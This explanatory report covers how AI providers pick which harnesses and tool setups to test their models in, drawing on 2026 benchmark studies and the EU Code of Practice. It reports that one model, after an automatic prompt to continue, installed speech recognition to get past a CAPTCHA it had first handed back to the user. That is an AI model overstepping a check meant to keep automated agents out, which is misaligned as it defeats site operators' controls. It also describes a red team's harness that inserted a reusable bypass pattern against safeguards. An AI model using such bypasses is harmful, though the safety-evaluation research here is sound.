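# Choosing Which Integrations to Test When an AI Model Can Be Built Into Any Number of Systems

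## Why a provider cannot test every integration

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text and other data, that can write, program, plan and answer questions in many fields. The company that develops the model and puts it on the market, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is its *provider*. Providers sell access to other companies, which build the models into their own systems, such as a bank's help desk or a program that repairs other programs. Anyone who builds a model into a system, or runs such a system, is a *downstream deployer*.

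On its own, a model only takes in text or images and returns text. To act, it needs software around it that passes it instructions, runs tools for it, keeps track of earlier steps, retries failures and ends the run. Engineers call this software a *harness* or *scaffold*. Deployers choose the harness, the tools and how much money to spend on each task, and those choices change what the model can do.

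A provider that wants to find out before release whether its model could help a criminal break into a hospital network has to test the model in particular setups, though its customers will go on to use others. There are too many possible setups to test them all, so the provider has to pick a few to represent the rest. "Represent" can mean several things here, and different meanings call for different choices of setups.

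### Following one agent through a task

An *agent* is a model in a harness that lets it work through a task over many steps. A harness that a provider ships for its own model is a *native harness*, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex is a convenient example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), explains how it works message by message. In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

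Codex first assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of the tools the model may request, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current folder, and finally the user's sentence. Codex sends this prompt to the model, which returns a request to run a command that prints the README. The model cannot open the file itself, so Codex runs the command on the user's machine, appends the file's text to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The model can then use the file's text to propose its next action. This loop repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model returns an ordinary message with no tool request and control passes back to the user.

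The prompt grows with every round, and each model has a *context window*, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called *compaction*. The model no longer has access to anything that compaction drops.

A deployer can change nearly every part of this. Bolin's sample prompt includes a weather forecast tool that the user connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to agents. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach. The sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, the programs that offer tools under the standard, so those tools have to enforce their own limits. A user who connects one more tool therefore changes both the agent's abilities and its protections. Stein (2026) points out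 in *How are AI agents used?* that autonomy depends on how someone configures the system, not on which tools it has. For example, Claude Code can work under default permissions or in a mode that skips the permission checks.

A *configuration* is one exact combination of model version, harness, tools, settings, safeguards and budget. An *integration* is a model built into a working system, in one configuration or a family of similar ones. A *reference integration* is one that a provider tests because it expects to learn something from the results about integrations it has not tested.

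### Counting the configurations

Suppose a provider's customers choose among 6 harnesses and 10 optional tools, and that they may switch on any subset of the tools. Ten tools have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, counting the empty one. Add 3 policies for handling a full context window, 4 budgets and 3 autonomy settings:

6 × 1,024 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 221,184 configurations

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in PI, an open harness with only four tools, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The model cost $4.66 a task, so one pass of the benchmark cost about $294, and one pass for each of the 221,184 configurations would cost about $65 million.

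That figure is on the low side. The same model cost $19.94 a task in DeepSeek's harness, which would bring the total to roughly $278 million. A single pass also gives only a rough measurement. If a configuration truly solves 60% of such tasks, chance will typically move its score on 63 of them by about six points in either direction. The provider would then have to repeat the process with tests for biology or persuasion, because a command-line benchmark doesn't measure those abilities.

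The imagined menu is also short compared with those of real harnesses. The six in the study by Li and colleagues range from Codex, with a single code-execution tool, to Claude Code, with 21 tools, and DeepSeek's harness, with 26. A set of 26 tools has about 67 million subsets. One harness stops the agent after 500 steps, while several have no turn limit. Even this large study, with 6,204 scored runs, covers only four or five harnesses for any one model, nearly all at their default settings.

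A fair objection to this count is that most of the 221,184 configurations barely differ. Removing a calendar tool, for example, should not affect how well a model attacks a web server. If each choice changed the score by a fixed number of points regardless of the others, the provider could calculate every configuration's score by testing only 23: one baseline, plus one for each alternative harness (5), tool (10), context policy (2), budget (3) and autonomy setting (2). At $294 each, those tests would cost under $7,000.

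But these choices interact. A web browser helps an agent little if it must stop after ten steps but a great deal if it can take a thousand. Li and colleagues found that changing the harness could reverse which of two models scored higher, so what a provider learned about harnesses from its last model may not hold for the next. A provider can shorten the list of integrations to test, but to do so safely it has to know which choices interact for the new model, and it finds that out by testing.

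The list of possible integrations also keeps growing. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, collected 177,436 public agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. That count leaves out private tools. Developers increasingly use AI to build these tools. Stein detected AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026. Each optional tool doubles the number of configurations, so adding an eleventh would bring the imagined provider's total to 442,368.

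New tools also tend to reach deployers before the provider's own products. Someone published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its assistant in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. A provider that tested only its own products that winter would have missed a tool its customers could already install. Bolin notes that MCP servers can change the list of tools they offer while a session is running, so the configuration can change even within one task.

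### What a small set could estimate

A provider that can test only a few configurations has to decide what those tests should estimate. Let *C* be the set of all configurations and *f(c)* the model's result in configuration *c*, such as the percentage of a set of hacking tasks that it solves. Let *p(c)* be the share of all use of the model that occurs in *c*, so that the shares add up to 1. At least three quantities are worth estimating.

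The *ceiling* is the highest result that any configuration reaches within a stated budget *B*:

M = max f(c), over all c in C that cost no more than B

The *usage-weighted average* counts each configuration by how much people use it:

A = Σ p(c) · f(c)

The third is the share of use in which the result exceeds a danger threshold *T*, a level above which the provider would want stronger protections:

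S = Σ p(c) · 1[f(c) > T]

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not.

The ceiling does not depend on *p(c)*, so a configuration that nobody uses today counts as much as the most popular one. This suits harms that one capable attacker could cause, because attackers choose their own configurations and will switch to whatever works. The average suits harms that add up over ordinary use, such as mistakes in routine work. The share above a threshold suits harms that begin only once a system is good enough at something, because the provider then needs to know how much of the traffic is past that point.

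To see how much the three can differ, suppose a model has only three configurations and the threshold is 25% of the hacking tasks.

| Configuration | Share of use, p(c) | Tasks solved, f(c) | Above 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support bot | 60% | 20% | no |
| Coding agent | 30% | 30% | yes |
| Security rig | 10% | 80% | yes |

The ceiling is 80%. The average is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 80 = 29%. The share of use above the threshold is 30% + 10% = 40%.

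Suppose the provider can test only one of these configurations. To estimate the ceiling, it should test the security rig. To estimate the average, it should test the coding agent, whose 30% is one point off, even though most use takes place in the support bot, whose result is nine points too low. To estimate the share of use above the threshold, it would come closest by testing the support bot, because a single configuration can only put all use above the threshold or none of it, and none is closer to the true 40%. But acting on that estimate would be a serious mistake, since the provider would conclude that no use of its model is dangerous. To estimate this share even reasonably well, a provider needs several configurations and some idea of how much people use each.

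Usage shares are hard to obtain. In Stein's data, tools for software work make up 67% of the tools developers published but 90% of downloads, so counting configurations and counting use give different results. A download also does not prove that any agent ever called the tool. Shares depend on the unit as well, since a system that runs all night might account for a tenth of the text a model processes but a thousandth of its users.

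*f(c)* can measure either capability or propensity. *Capability* is what a model can do when someone sets it up well and directs it to do a task. *Propensity* is what it tends to do of its own accord in a given setting, such as whether it deceives a user when honesty would make it fail the task. The same formulas apply to both, but the setup that brings out the most skill may not bring out the worst conduct. *Elicitation* means drawing out what a model can do, with better prompts, tools, harnesses, computing budgets or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). *Under-elicitation* occurs when a test result falls below what the model could do with a better setup. A provider that tested only the support bot and took 20% as the model's maximum would be severely under-eliciting it.

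### Three kinds of claim, and the harness each needs

OpenAI tries to tie the choice of harness to the purpose of a test in its advice on independent testing, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026). The playbook starts from the claim that the evaluator wants to support.

One kind of claim is that a system can complete a certain type of task when the setup draws out its strongest credible performance. To support such a claim, OpenAI recommends using the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably employ. If the score is still rising as the budget grows, the evaluator should report it as a lower bound.

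To claim that one system outperforms another in a controlled comparison, an evaluator holds tasks, scoring and budget fixed and uses either one common harness or a small standard set chosen in advance. OpenAI concedes that a custom harness for every system and task would elicit more capability, but considers that impractical for now. A common harness may lack a feature that one of the models needs. Without compaction, for example, a model that handles long tasks well may look mediocre.

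The remaining kind concerns the robustness of *safeguards*, the filters, monitors and blocks around a model that should stop misuse. The evaluator needs a setup that produces the strongest credible attack by a defined adversary, and that includes the adversary's harness. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, its red team (testers who play the attacker) used Codex to build a custom harness that inserted a reusable bypass pattern into the conversation and preserved it from turn to turn. Testing only prompts typed by hand would have supported a narrower conclusion. OpenAI also warns that an attack budget far beyond the real adversary's makes the danger look greater than it is.

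These categories match the three quantities only partly. Strong elicitation is meant to measure the ceiling. Safeguard testing is also meant to measure a ceiling, the most successful attack within the attacker's budget when the safeguards are on. A controlled comparison estimates the difference between two models in the same harness, and it can be sound even if neither model's ceiling is known. None of the three estimates the usage-weighted average or the share of use above a threshold. The playbook comes closest where OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, because users are likely to rely on it, but Codex is only one of the many harnesses that deployers use. In a footnote, OpenAI also leaves open how evaluators should handle propensity, since it is unclear how the harness affects those results. The categories therefore leave out much of what matters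 to a company mainly worried about what its model will do across thousands of customers' systems.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European rules do take expected use into account. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission has had enforcement powers over these providers since 2 August 2026. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these range from requests for information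 to fines of up to 3% of global turnover and the recall of a model.

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the choice of test setups. It commits signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting computing budgets, scaffolding, tools and prompts. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario, and they must match the model's expected use context, for instance with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. To determine that context, they take into account integrations planned or considered for the model. They also take into account integrations now in use for similar models, if they know of them and cannot exclude a similar use of their own model.

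The duty about misuse actors concerns the ceiling, with the attacker's resources as the budget *B*. The size of that budget depends on the scenarios, which each signatory writes for itself under a general requirement that they be appropriate. The drafters specified resources for one adversary, about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, but they did so for protecting unreleased models against theft. No such figure applies to elicitation, so a signatory that assumes a lone amateur sets itself a much easier test than one that assumes a ransomware gang.

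The duty about expected use accounts for *p(c)* only crudely, because any integration that someone plans or already uses is relevant, whether it serves ten people or ten million. Signatories do not have to test each one. The integrations only have to "inform" the match, and the drafters did not specify how many configurations to test or how to weight them.

Much then depends on the two conditions for integrations of similar models. The phrase "known to the Signatory" limits the duty to what the company actually knows. Taken alone, it means that a provider that never looks at how customers build on its models has fewer integrations to match. But Signatories must also gather information about each risk that does not depend on their own model, for which the suggested methods include market analyses and web searches. They must monitor their models after release, and the drafters suggest watching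 software repositories for patterns of use. In the opening recitals, Signatories also recognise that assessment should cover the software into which a model may be integrated "as reasonably foreseeable". A company that had skipped all of this would struggle to claim that it did not know about an integration. Still, an integration inside a customer's private network may stay unknown to a diligent provider, and Appendix 3.2 does not then oblige the provider to match it.

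The "cannot exclude" condition, by contrast, is broad, because a provider meets it whenever it cannot rule out a similar use, even if it thinks that use unlikely and has no evidence that it will occur. Suppose a security company publishes a harness that connects a competing provider's comparable model to a network scanner. A provider that knows of the harness and sells access to the general public can hardly rule out that someone will use the harness with its model. On the most natural reading, a clause against hacking in the terms of service would not change that, since a prohibition does not make the use impossible. A provider that sold only to a few vetted hospitals, with a fixed list of tools, could rule it out. For a model sold to the general public, this second condition will therefore rarely narrow the set of integrations, and the limit in practice is what the provider knows.

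The word "similar" may matter as much as either phrase. The glossary defines a similar model as one that the signatory assumes, based on the public or private information it has, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances (the tools, access and other means that its setting gives it). Rivals' models can qualify. But a model far more capable than anything on the market might have no similar models in this sense, and the provider would then have no evidence from existing deployments for the release where it has most reason to want it. The glossary partly addresses this by counting "safe reference models" as similar models, and these can include a provider's own earlier models once they have been through a full risk assessment. It is unclear from the text whether the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, would hold a provider to its older customers'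 integrations on that basis. If it did not, the second duty would cover only planned and considered integrations, which the provider would know mainly from its own product plans and from what customers had told it before the launch.

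## How much results change from one integration to another

A provider could test just one integration if every reasonable harness gave a model the same score to within a point or two. Several groups of researchers measured the differences in 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict. Some found gaps of more than 20 points between harnesses running the same model, while others could barely distinguish the harnesses.

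### One model in five harnesses

Li and colleagues designed their study to expose such gaps. They took four harnesses that accept any model: PI, DeepSeek's harness, OpenHands (an open platform for coding agents) and openJiuwen (a framework from which they assembled a plain coding agent). They ran each harness with five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Adding Claude Code with Claude and Codex with GPT made 22 pairings. They tested every pairing on 120 everyday terminal tasks (TUA-Bench), 99 professional workflows (ALE-CLI) and the 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, and the 22 pairings on three benchmarks made 66 configurations. They added no prompts, and no tools except those the benchmarks supply.

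The gaps were widest on Terminal-Bench 4. Claude solved 57.1% of the tasks in OpenHands and 30.2% in PI, while GPT solved 49.2% in OpenHands and 60.3% in PI.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | Points below Claude's highest | Distance from Claude's mean (42.5%) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 0 | +14.6 | 49.2% |
| Native (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2% | 7.9 | +6.7 | 55.6% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 15.9 | −1.3 | 54.0% |
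| DeepSeek's harness | 34.9% | 22.2 | −7.6 | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 27.0 | −12.4 | 60.3% |

If Anthropic had picked one of these five harnesses at random as its only reference, its score would have been, on average, 14.6 points below the highest that Li and colleagues observed (57.1%) and 8.5 points from the mean. If it had picked PI, it would have concluded that Claude solves fewer than a third of these tasks, when a customer with a free, public harness could get it to solve more than half. The real errors could be larger, since a purpose-built harness might beat 57.1% and the plain mean of five harnesses is only a stand-in for the usage-weighted average.

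GPT's column reverses Claude's at both ends. OpenHands gave Claude its highest score and GPT its lowest, and PI did the opposite.

### Why a harness can lose a task that the model could solve

To find out where the differences came from, Li and colleagues read the logs of ten pairs of Terminal-Bench runs, in which the same model attempted the same task in OpenHands and in PI. They marked 192 moments when something had visibly gone wrong. In 180 of them, the model responded without a prompt from the harness. It usually tried to diagnose or patch the fault, and this worked 116 times out of 133. So the models could mostly repair errors if they received some sign of them. The outcome of a run usually depended on whether the harness returned the failure as feedback that the model could use.

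PI sets no default time limit on the commands it runs, so the model receives nothing if a command hangs. On two of the benchmarks, 34 PI runs ended waiting on a command that never returned. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failed actions. This rule cut off 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. Kimi accounted for 48 of them because it kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. When a model's response hits the length limit, PI ends the run, whereas openJiuwen prompts the model to continue. Of the 100 runs that openJiuwen resumed, 48 scored above zero.

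One task shows how the harness can change the result. Kimi had to move a text box in an image, and it launched the image editor GIMP with a script that lacked a quit command, so GIMP never exited. In PI, Kimi received no further output, and the run expired after 40 minutes with no output file. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the missing quit command, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it, and finished in 11 minutes. Li and colleagues concede that this run was partly lucky, because GIMP happened to save the image before it hung.

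The same facts help explain why GPT did well in PI. It set its own time limits on more than half of its commands there, so the missing default hurt it less. The published cases centre on Kimi and GPT, and Claude's result, 36 tasks solved in OpenHands but only 19 in PI, remains largely unexplained.

### Studies that found small differences

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 terminal tasks in three open-source harnesses: Goose, OpenCode and a version of OpenHands. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses. Each task was worth 2 points, and the uncertainty interval for the 8-point gap ran from 0 to 18.

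Costs differed far more. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens (the small units of text by which providers bill) for each task solved, while OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. Differences in how the harnesses count tokens may explain some of this gap, but hardly most of it. Each harness also tended to fail in its own way, which was much the same with both models. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, the OpenHands version sometimes submitted a plausible but wrong solution, and OpenCode tended to run out of time. These differences would matter to a deployer even where pass rates are equal, because somebody has to catch the wrong solutions.

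In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models much longer work, 36 AI research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. They ran each model in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in its native harness, with three attempts per task. The models ranked in the same order in every harness. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model's best-of-three score differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, and its average by up to 0.055. The harness therefore affected how reliably a model reached its best result more than how good that result was. This is mildly reassuring for a provider that wants to estimate a model's best performance, because repeated attempts may compensate for a mediocre harness. But the evidence comes from only three models in mature, well-maintained harnesses.

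Neither Li and colleagues' 66-configuration study nor Vats and Golev's study shows how much a score would have changed if the researchers had run the same configuration again. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) used that variation as the baseline for judging differences between integrations. They ran seven models through Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent (which gives the model little more than a command line) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed.

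On the 45 hardest bugs, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. On 447 other bugs, which allow finer measurement, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent over four models was 0.2 points. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model run in all three harnesses, solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard bugs in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

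Single runs also produced false alarms about harness effects. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Liu and Han still found two large effects. With the small model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed both other harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard bugs, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs.

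The harness might also matter less as models get better. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode on ten Qwen and DeepSeek models of increasing strength. On bug repair, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenCode scored 34.3% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. But one of the weakest DeepSeek models also gained little from OpenCode, perhaps because it could not use the extra features.

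This pattern does not hold for all work. Hu and colleagues found the reverse on ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild a whole program from scratch and only the newest models consistently gained from the elaborate harness. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. Their explanation is that bug repair follows a fairly fixed routine that model developers have trained for heavily, whereas in open-ended projects a model does better if it can exploit better tools. Dangerous tasks such as a long attack on a computer network look more like the open-ended projects, so a provider should not assume that a better model needs less care in choosing a harness.

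### What may reconcile them

Much of the disagreement comes from sample size. Liu and Han found that a rerun flips 13% of tasks, which offers a rough way to check the large gaps on Terminal-Bench 4. At the same rate, two runs of the same configuration would disagree on about 8 of the 63 tasks. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the typical net difference is √8, or nearly 3 tasks, which is about 4.5 points. Claude's fall from 36 tasks to 19 is around six times that size, far too large to come from a lucky run. Its lead over GPT in OpenHands, 36 tasks to 31, is less than twice the typical difference and could be chance. The 13% comes from another benchmark and other models, and choosing the highest and lowest of five scores exaggerates the spread somewhat, but neither problem is big enough to account for the 27-point fall.

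Small studies can also miss real differences. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true 13-point difference only about half the time. So when Vats and Golev find no clear difference on 50 tasks, the harnesses may still differ. Liu and Han's larger task set can rule out big differences. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on one model, the gap is within 5 points.

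How much results change also depends on the task. The small effects come mostly from bug repair and the large ones from hard, long command-line work, which fits what Hu and colleagues found. Effects vary outside coding too. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash edited spreadsheets equally well, to within 2 points, in all of Liu and Han's harnesses. But in *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 67 office tasks in ten languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.92 out of 1 in Claude Code and 0.70 in Codex. Each score is the best of three full runs, so one unlucky run cannot explain the gap. GLM-5.1's scores varied by only 0.009 on the same tasks in the same four harnesses.

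Harness quality probably explains several of the largest gaps. In the most striking cases, a harness had a specific fault that affected a particular model, such as a shell without a time limit. OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B seems to have a similar cause. OpenCode does not ask a model to continue after the length limit cuts off its response, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. With a higher limit on the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but could be chance. Liu and Han also cite a study of another harness that scored 19.1% when its developers connected it to the benchmark with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Differences between harnesses can easily reflect how carefully each was set up.

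Whether a provider should count harness faults depends on what it is estimating. An estimate of the most a model can do should exclude a fault such as a hanging shell, because a skilled attacker will notice and fix it. Thousands of ordinary customers will not fix it, so it should count toward an estimate of average performance. The studies that found small effects also removed some of the variation that real customers introduce. Vats and Golev gave all their harnesses nearly the same instructions, and Liu and Han gave theirs the same step limit and blocked internet access.

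In early runs with internet access, Liu and Han's DeepSeek and Qwen agents looked up the published fix for the bug in 312 of 439 attempts. The runs that found the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for runs that never went online. Claude models looked up the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. Liu and Han rightly excluded these runs as a measure of skill, but the runs show that one configuration setting can change what some models do on most tasks while barely affecting others.

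Integrations with equal scores can have very different costs. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash, with no detectable gain in bugs solved. Two harnesses that look equivalent when spending is unlimited may therefore score differently under a tight budget.

### Main effects and interactions

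Statisticians separate two ways in which a harness can change a score. Write the score of model *m* in harness *h* as

f(m, h) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h)

Here μ is the average over all models and harnesses. The *main effects*, α(m) and β(h), are how far model *m* and harness *h* each lie above or below that average. The *interaction*, γ(m, h), is how much better or worse model *m* does in harness *h* than the main effects predict.

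Claude scored 57.1 in OpenHands and 30.2 in PI, while GPT scored 49.2 in OpenHands and 60.3 in PI. The average of the four scores is 49.2. Claude averages 5.6 points below that and GPT 5.6 above, while OpenHands averages 4.0 above and PI 4.0 below. From these main effects alone, Claude in OpenHands would score 49.2 − 5.6 + 4.0 = 47.6. It scored 57.1, so the interaction between model and integration is +9.5 points, larger than either main effect. The interaction is also +9.5 for GPT in PI, and it is −9.5 for Claude in PI and GPT in OpenHands.

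Averaging across models hides how much the choice of harness can matter for one of them. Over all five models on Terminal-Bench 4, the four general harnesses score between 27.9% and 34.6%, a spread of less than 7 points, but for Claude the choice of harness makes a difference of 27 points.

When models and harnesses interact, a provider can't measure how much a single reference harness understates one model's score and add that amount to every later result. This correction would work if there were only main effects, because the harness would then understate every model by the same amount. Claude's score in PI is 27 points below its highest observed score. A provider that added 27 points to GPT's result in PI would estimate 87%, but PI is already GPT's best harness in the study, at 60.3%.

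A single reference integration that is close to average for some models can also be far from average for another. openJiuwen scores within 2.2 points of the mean for both Claude and GPT on all three benchmarks, but for Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4 it scores 28.6% against a mean of 17.1%.

The best harness can also depend on the task. In *Finding the Right Fit*, it changed from one benchmark to another for four of the five models. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each had a different best harness on every benchmark. The exception was Kimi, which did best with openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. Even for Kimi, openJiuwen's advantage over PI on professional workflows was 24.8 points for life-science tasks but slightly negative for computing and mathematics.

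The effect of an individual setting can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han switched off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses, which is within the noise. A provider that had tested this setting only in Claude Code would have concluded that it did not matter.

Liu and Han's results suggest that most pairings of a capable model with a competent harness behave much alike on familiar work, and that a minority differ by 8 points or more. Nobody has shown how to predict which pairings those are without running them, so a provider that tests only a single reference integration would have no way to notice that it had picked one of these pairings.

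### Whether safety results carry over

These studies all measured skill. OpenAI's playbook left open how the harness affects propensity, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest direct test of that so far. Gringras published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, then put the same questions to the February 2026 versions of six models in four setups. This produced 62,808 responses, or 60,112 after exclusions. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests, mistaken refusal of harmless ones, and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

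In the baseline setup, the model answers the question directly. In ReAct, it can reason and call simple tools in a loop. In the multi-agent setup, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first may revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers.

The models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time in the baseline, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% in the multi-agent setup and 68.6% in map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat results within 2 points of the baseline as practically equivalent, which covers both ReAct and the multi-agent setup. Map-reduce fell 7.3 points below the baseline.

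Most of that fall seems to come from a change in question format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when the model split a question into sub-questions, these usually left out the answer options. The final step then had to match open-ended answers to options that the earlier steps had never received. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing the format of the same items moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. For example, models avoided sycophancy in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. Gringras scored the two formats by different methods, so some of this gap may come from the scoring.

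The 7.3-point difference is therefore poor evidence that a model behaves worse inside a map-reduce system, but it is better evidence about the system as a whole. Truthful answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, and a customer whose software splits questions this way would receive those wrong answers whatever the cause.

The reassuring results for ReAct and the multi-agent setup deserve somewhat less weight because they are averages over models that moved in different directions. With the critic, GPT-5.2 became 3.9 points less safe and Llama 4 became 3.8 points safer. On sycophancy in map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 got worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 improved by 18.8, while the average over all models barely moved. An average over six companies' models is therefore of little use to a provider assessing its own. The ReAct setup was also a very limited agent. Its only tools were a calculator, a text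 search over the prompt and a scratchpad, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the logged runs. In the rest, ReAct amounted to a single answer with a different prompt. These results are weak evidence about how a model would behave with access to a company's email and servers.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the problem extends beyond format. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. Inferring an agent's conduct from the answer requires assuming that the model behaves the same way inside a harness. The paper gives four reasons to doubt this assumption. First, an agent's input is long and messy, and the fact that matters may be in one email among dozens, whereas a questionnaire states it outright. Second, an agent builds its own sequence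 of actions instead of choosing from the few options a questionnaire usually offers. Third, an agent acts over many steps and adapts to what happens. Fourth, its harness adds memory and planning that change how the model processes the task. The paper also cites experiments in which models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents.

They call their argument preliminary, and questionnaires can still be useful even if it is right, because a model that endorses something harmful in its answers already gives cause for concern. The problem is mainly with inferring good conduct from good answers. Gringras's results are consistent with this worry but cannot confirm it, because none of the four setups let the model do anything with real consequences.

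In the runs of *Finding the Right Fit*, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, while working on an everyday task. In PI, DeepSeek's harness and openJiuwen, it stopped and asked the user to complete the puzzle. PI and DeepSeek's harness ended the run there. openJiuwen automatically sends a generic message to continue when a run stops without a completion marker, and it did so twice. GPT-6 Astra then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the puzzle and got through.

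This happened once. openJiuwen sent the same message in eight other GPT runs on that benchmark, and it made no such difference. Even so, a provider that had tested this behaviour only in PI would have recorded that the model hands such checks back to a person. The harness feature that changed the outcome was an ordinary convenience that a deployer could add without thinking of it as a safety setting. To apply a safety result from one integration to another, a provider would need to know that both send the model the same text, give it the same tools, and do the same thing when it stops.

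## Testing with a small fixed set of reference agents

One response to this variation is to keep the harness fixed, as OpenAI recommends for controlled comparisons. An evaluator publishes the code and settings of one or a few harnesses and runs every model through them under the same conditions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, call this a *locked-harness protocol*. They also accept a *factorial protocol*, in which the evaluator deliberately varies the harness and reports how much of the variation comes from models, harnesses and their interaction. Li and colleagues' 22 pairings came close to a factorial protocol. Locking the harness is much cheaper and gives a clear ranking of models, though strictly the ranking holds only for the harness used.

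### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. To compare models with each other and over time, METR measures their *time horizon*. A model with a time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself usually works faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lays out the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it pays professionals to attempt most of them so that it can time their successes. The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates success to human time. In a simple form the curve is

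P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. With h = 2 hours and k = 1, the model would solve 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

For most of these measurements, METR (2026) uses two harnesses. ReAct is the simple loop of actions and results that Gringras also tested. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each step, several copies propose actions in parallel, and further copies rate the proposals. The harness then executes only the highest-rated action. METR first built Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but has not tuned either harness to any one company's models.

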